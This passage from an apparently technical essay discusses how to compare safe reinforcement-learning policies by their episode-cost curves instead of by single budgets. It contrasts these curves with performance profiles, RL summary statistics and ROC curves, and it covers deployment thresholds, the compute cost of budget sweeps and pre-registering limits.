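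Other averages over budgets have the same problem. If the weights on the budgets add up to 1, the weighted average of the pass rates equals the average, over episodes, of the total weight on the budgets that each episode meets. So choosing the weights means deciding how much worse each increase in cost is. With equal weights up to $D$, every unit of cost up to $D$ counts as equally harmful, and any cost beyond $D$ is ignored. A single budget is the extreme case, with all the weight in one place, and DSRL's average over three budgets also depends on a choice of weights.

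Anyone who publishes such an average should state the weights and justify them. Knowing where the robots will work can justify a choice of weights. Suppose a company runs robots at ten equally busy sites, seven with a limit of 10 and three with a limit of 50. Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 then give the share of all episodes that will stay within their own site's limit, which is 90 per cent for A, 30 for B and 65 for C. If only one site had a limit of 10 and the other nine had a limit of 50, the shares would be 90, 90 and 95, and C would come first. The company can check its weights against its list of sites, but a benchmark designer who doesn't know where the robots will work can't do this.

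Vincent's team avoids the problem by not ranking policies whose curves cross, but a buyer still has to choose one of A, B and C.

### Similar curves in other fields

In one study of optimization software, a solver was called "competitive" or "very competitive" depending on how close its running time came to the fastest. Dolan and Moré (2002), in *Benchmarking Optimization Software with Performance Profiles*, objected to the "arbitrary choice of limits" behind these labels. They proposed the performance profile, which plots the share of problems that a solver finishes within each multiple of the fastest solver's time.

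Their results also had crossing curves. On one set of problems, the solver LOQO was fastest 61 per cent of the time, MINOS was the most efficient choice for someone who needed to solve 75 per cent of the problems, and SNOPT solved over 90 per cent if allowed more than 40 times the best time. Each had the highest curve somewhere. Dolan and Moré needed two plots with different ranges, and then a logarithmic scale, to fit everything in. Cost curves need similar care, because a plot that stops at a budget of 50 would hide how bad A's ten worst episodes are. (A logarithmic axis has no place for a cost of zero, but plotting the logarithm of cost plus one gets round this.)

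Performance profiles with more than two solvers are easy to misread because they measure every solver against the fastest one present, so removing the leader can change the order of the rest. In *A Note on Performance Profiles for Benchmarking Software* (Gould and Scott, 2016), three solvers ran on 207 problems. The solver mi35 had the lowest curve for multiples of the fastest time up to 5, and looked like the worst. When Gould and Scott removed the leading solver and redrew the plot, mi35 was ahead of the other remaining solver for multiples up to 10. In their made-up example, a solver that wins none of the five problems wins three once the leader is removed. Their remedy is to remove the leader and redraw the plot repeatedly until two solvers remain.

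A cost curve avoids this fault as long as it uses absolute costs, because adding or removing a policy doesn't change the other policies' curves. *Model-Based Derivative-Free Optimization Methods and Software* (2022) draws the same distinction between performance profiles and data profiles, which measure a solver's effort against the size of the problem. The fault would return if an evaluator divided each policy's cost by the lowest cost any policy had from the same start.

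In reinforcement learning, *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) recommends plotting the share of training runs that score above each possible threshold, pooled over many tasks. It reports that such curves often cross at several points and that one algorithm rarely dominates another. Three features make this tool less suitable for safety costs:

- Each run's score is an average over episodes, so A would appear as a single run with a cost of 30 and its ten bad episodes would disappear.
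- The confidence bands hold at each threshold separately. A reader who searches the plot for a place where two bands separate will find false differences more often than 5 per cent of the time.
- Pooling tasks requires comparable scores, and 20 units of cost may mean very different things on two tasks.

The same paper offers several one-number summaries and finds that the order of algorithms depends on the summary used. Its preferred summary, the interquartile mean, drops the highest and lowest quarters of the runs and averages the rest. This is sensible for game scores with a few outliers. Applied to episode costs, it would give B 20, C 15 and A a perfect score of zero, because all of A's bad episodes are in the discarded highest quarter.

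Another of its summaries, the chance that one algorithm beats another, needs no threshold. Adapted to costs, it compares one random episode from each policy. A has the lower cost 90 per cent of the time against either B or C, and B and C are even. But the paper points out that this measure ignores the size of the difference, so A's losses by 280 count no more than its wins by 20.

Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curves are the best-known relative of the cost curve. They show how a classifier's correct detections and false alarms both increase as its threshold loosens. Both axes run from 0 to 100 per cent, so computing the full area under the curve requires no cut-off like $D$. But that area includes thresholds no user would choose, and when two curves cross, the classifier with the larger area can be worse at the false-alarm rate that matters. Restricting the area to a relevant range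 requires choosing that range. Unlike an ROC curve, which shows both sides of its trade-off, a cost curve has the further disadvantage of omitting return, so the procedure prints return separately.

A more practical complaint is that there would be too many plots to read. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested two algorithms on 59 tasks, and a curve for each pair would have meant more than a hundred plots. They prefer to report the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the runs' scores, rescaled so that tasks are comparable. For A's episode costs, that range is 0 to 300 before rescaling, which shows that some episodes go badly. But if only four of A's 100 episodes had gone wrong, the range would be 0 to 0, so the choice of percentile again determines which failures count. The list of winners by interval is a better way to save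 space, since it takes only a few lines per task and the full curves can go in an appendix or a data file.

### When someone has to decide

A hospital buying a robot needs a yes or a no, and so does a regulator. A cost curve alone doesn't give them one, which is a strong objection to publishing only the curve. It doesn't justify a benchmark designer's choice of limit, though, because the people who will use the robot should set that limit.

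Vincent's team shows how such a decision can work. They tested a robot that had learned to pour ice from a red cup into a sink. It succeeded in 38 of 50 attempts when no other red object was in view and in 4 of 50 when one was. The 95 per cent lower confidence limits on its success rate were 64.1 and 3.5 per cent. A user who requires a success rate of at least 60 per cent can therefore deploy it in the first setting but not in the second.

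The same approach works for costs. Suppose an operator decides before the test that 95 per cent of episodes must cost 25 or less. B and C meet that limit in all 100 episodes, which puts their true pass rates at 97 per cent or more. A meets it in only 90, so it fails. The operator buys B because it has a higher return than C. A second operator with a limit of 10 would see from the published curve that B fails every time.

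### The price of a sweep

Sweeping over budgets takes a lot of compute only when each budget requires new training. The 2,480 runs by Spoor and colleagues would have kept a 16-core processor busy for 148 days, but 2,000 of them went into mapping the frontiers of return against cost. The other 480 compared three methods at two limits on eight tasks, so one more limit would have added 240 runs, or about two weeks on the same processor. Xu and colleagues swept four limits in 24 runs, compared with 90 for their main safety experiments.

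Many teams can therefore train policies with two or three different budgets, and the evaluator can then draw a full curve for each policy. The evaluator should label each curve with its training budget, because training with another budget would produce a different policy.

Policies that take the budget as an input, such as those that Bai and colleagues tested, avoid the retraining, but the input may have little effect. In *Certified Safety Curation* (2026), CDT received cost targets from the full budget down to a fifth of it, and on eight navigation tasks it went over budget at every target. On CarGoal1, its mean cost fell only from 40.9 to 37.8, and on PointButton1 it stayed near 100 against a budget of 25. A test at one target could not have shown how little the input did. The paper's explanation is that the recordings lack suitable episodes to copy.

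### Fixing the limit before the test

Reporting results at many budgets could make selective reporting easier, since each team could advertise the budget at which its own policy wins. Teams can avoid this by fixing one budget in advance, giving the verdict at that budget, and printing the whole curve beside it. Readers can then see whether the winning policy leads over a wide range of budgets or only near the chosen one.

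The DKW band covers all budgets at once, so it remains valid even if someone picks a budget after looking at the curve. An ordinary confidence interval is not valid if someone picked the budget because it gave the best-looking result. Neither protects against an evaluator who keeps running episodes until the result looks good, so Vincent and colleagues advise writing down the number of episodes and the rule for choosing starting states before starting.

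A fixed rule can also stop designers from adjusting the budget task by task. In OmniPiano, the budget is 5 per cent of the episode's steps when the cost counts violations and 2 per cent when it measures how far they exceed the limit, so anyone can work out the budget for a new piece of music before training starts. But the rule doesn't show that either percentage is safe, and a number chosen in advance can be as arbitrary as one chosen afterwards.

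The curve also depends on how a violation is defined. SafeVLA-Bench uses a force limit of 200 newtons, for example, and every other reasonable limit would need its own cost curve. If two curves cross within the range of defensible budgets, running more episodes will only locate the crossing more precisely. Someone still has to decide whether ten episodes at a cost of 300 each are worse than a hundred at 20 each, and that depends on what the robot hits.
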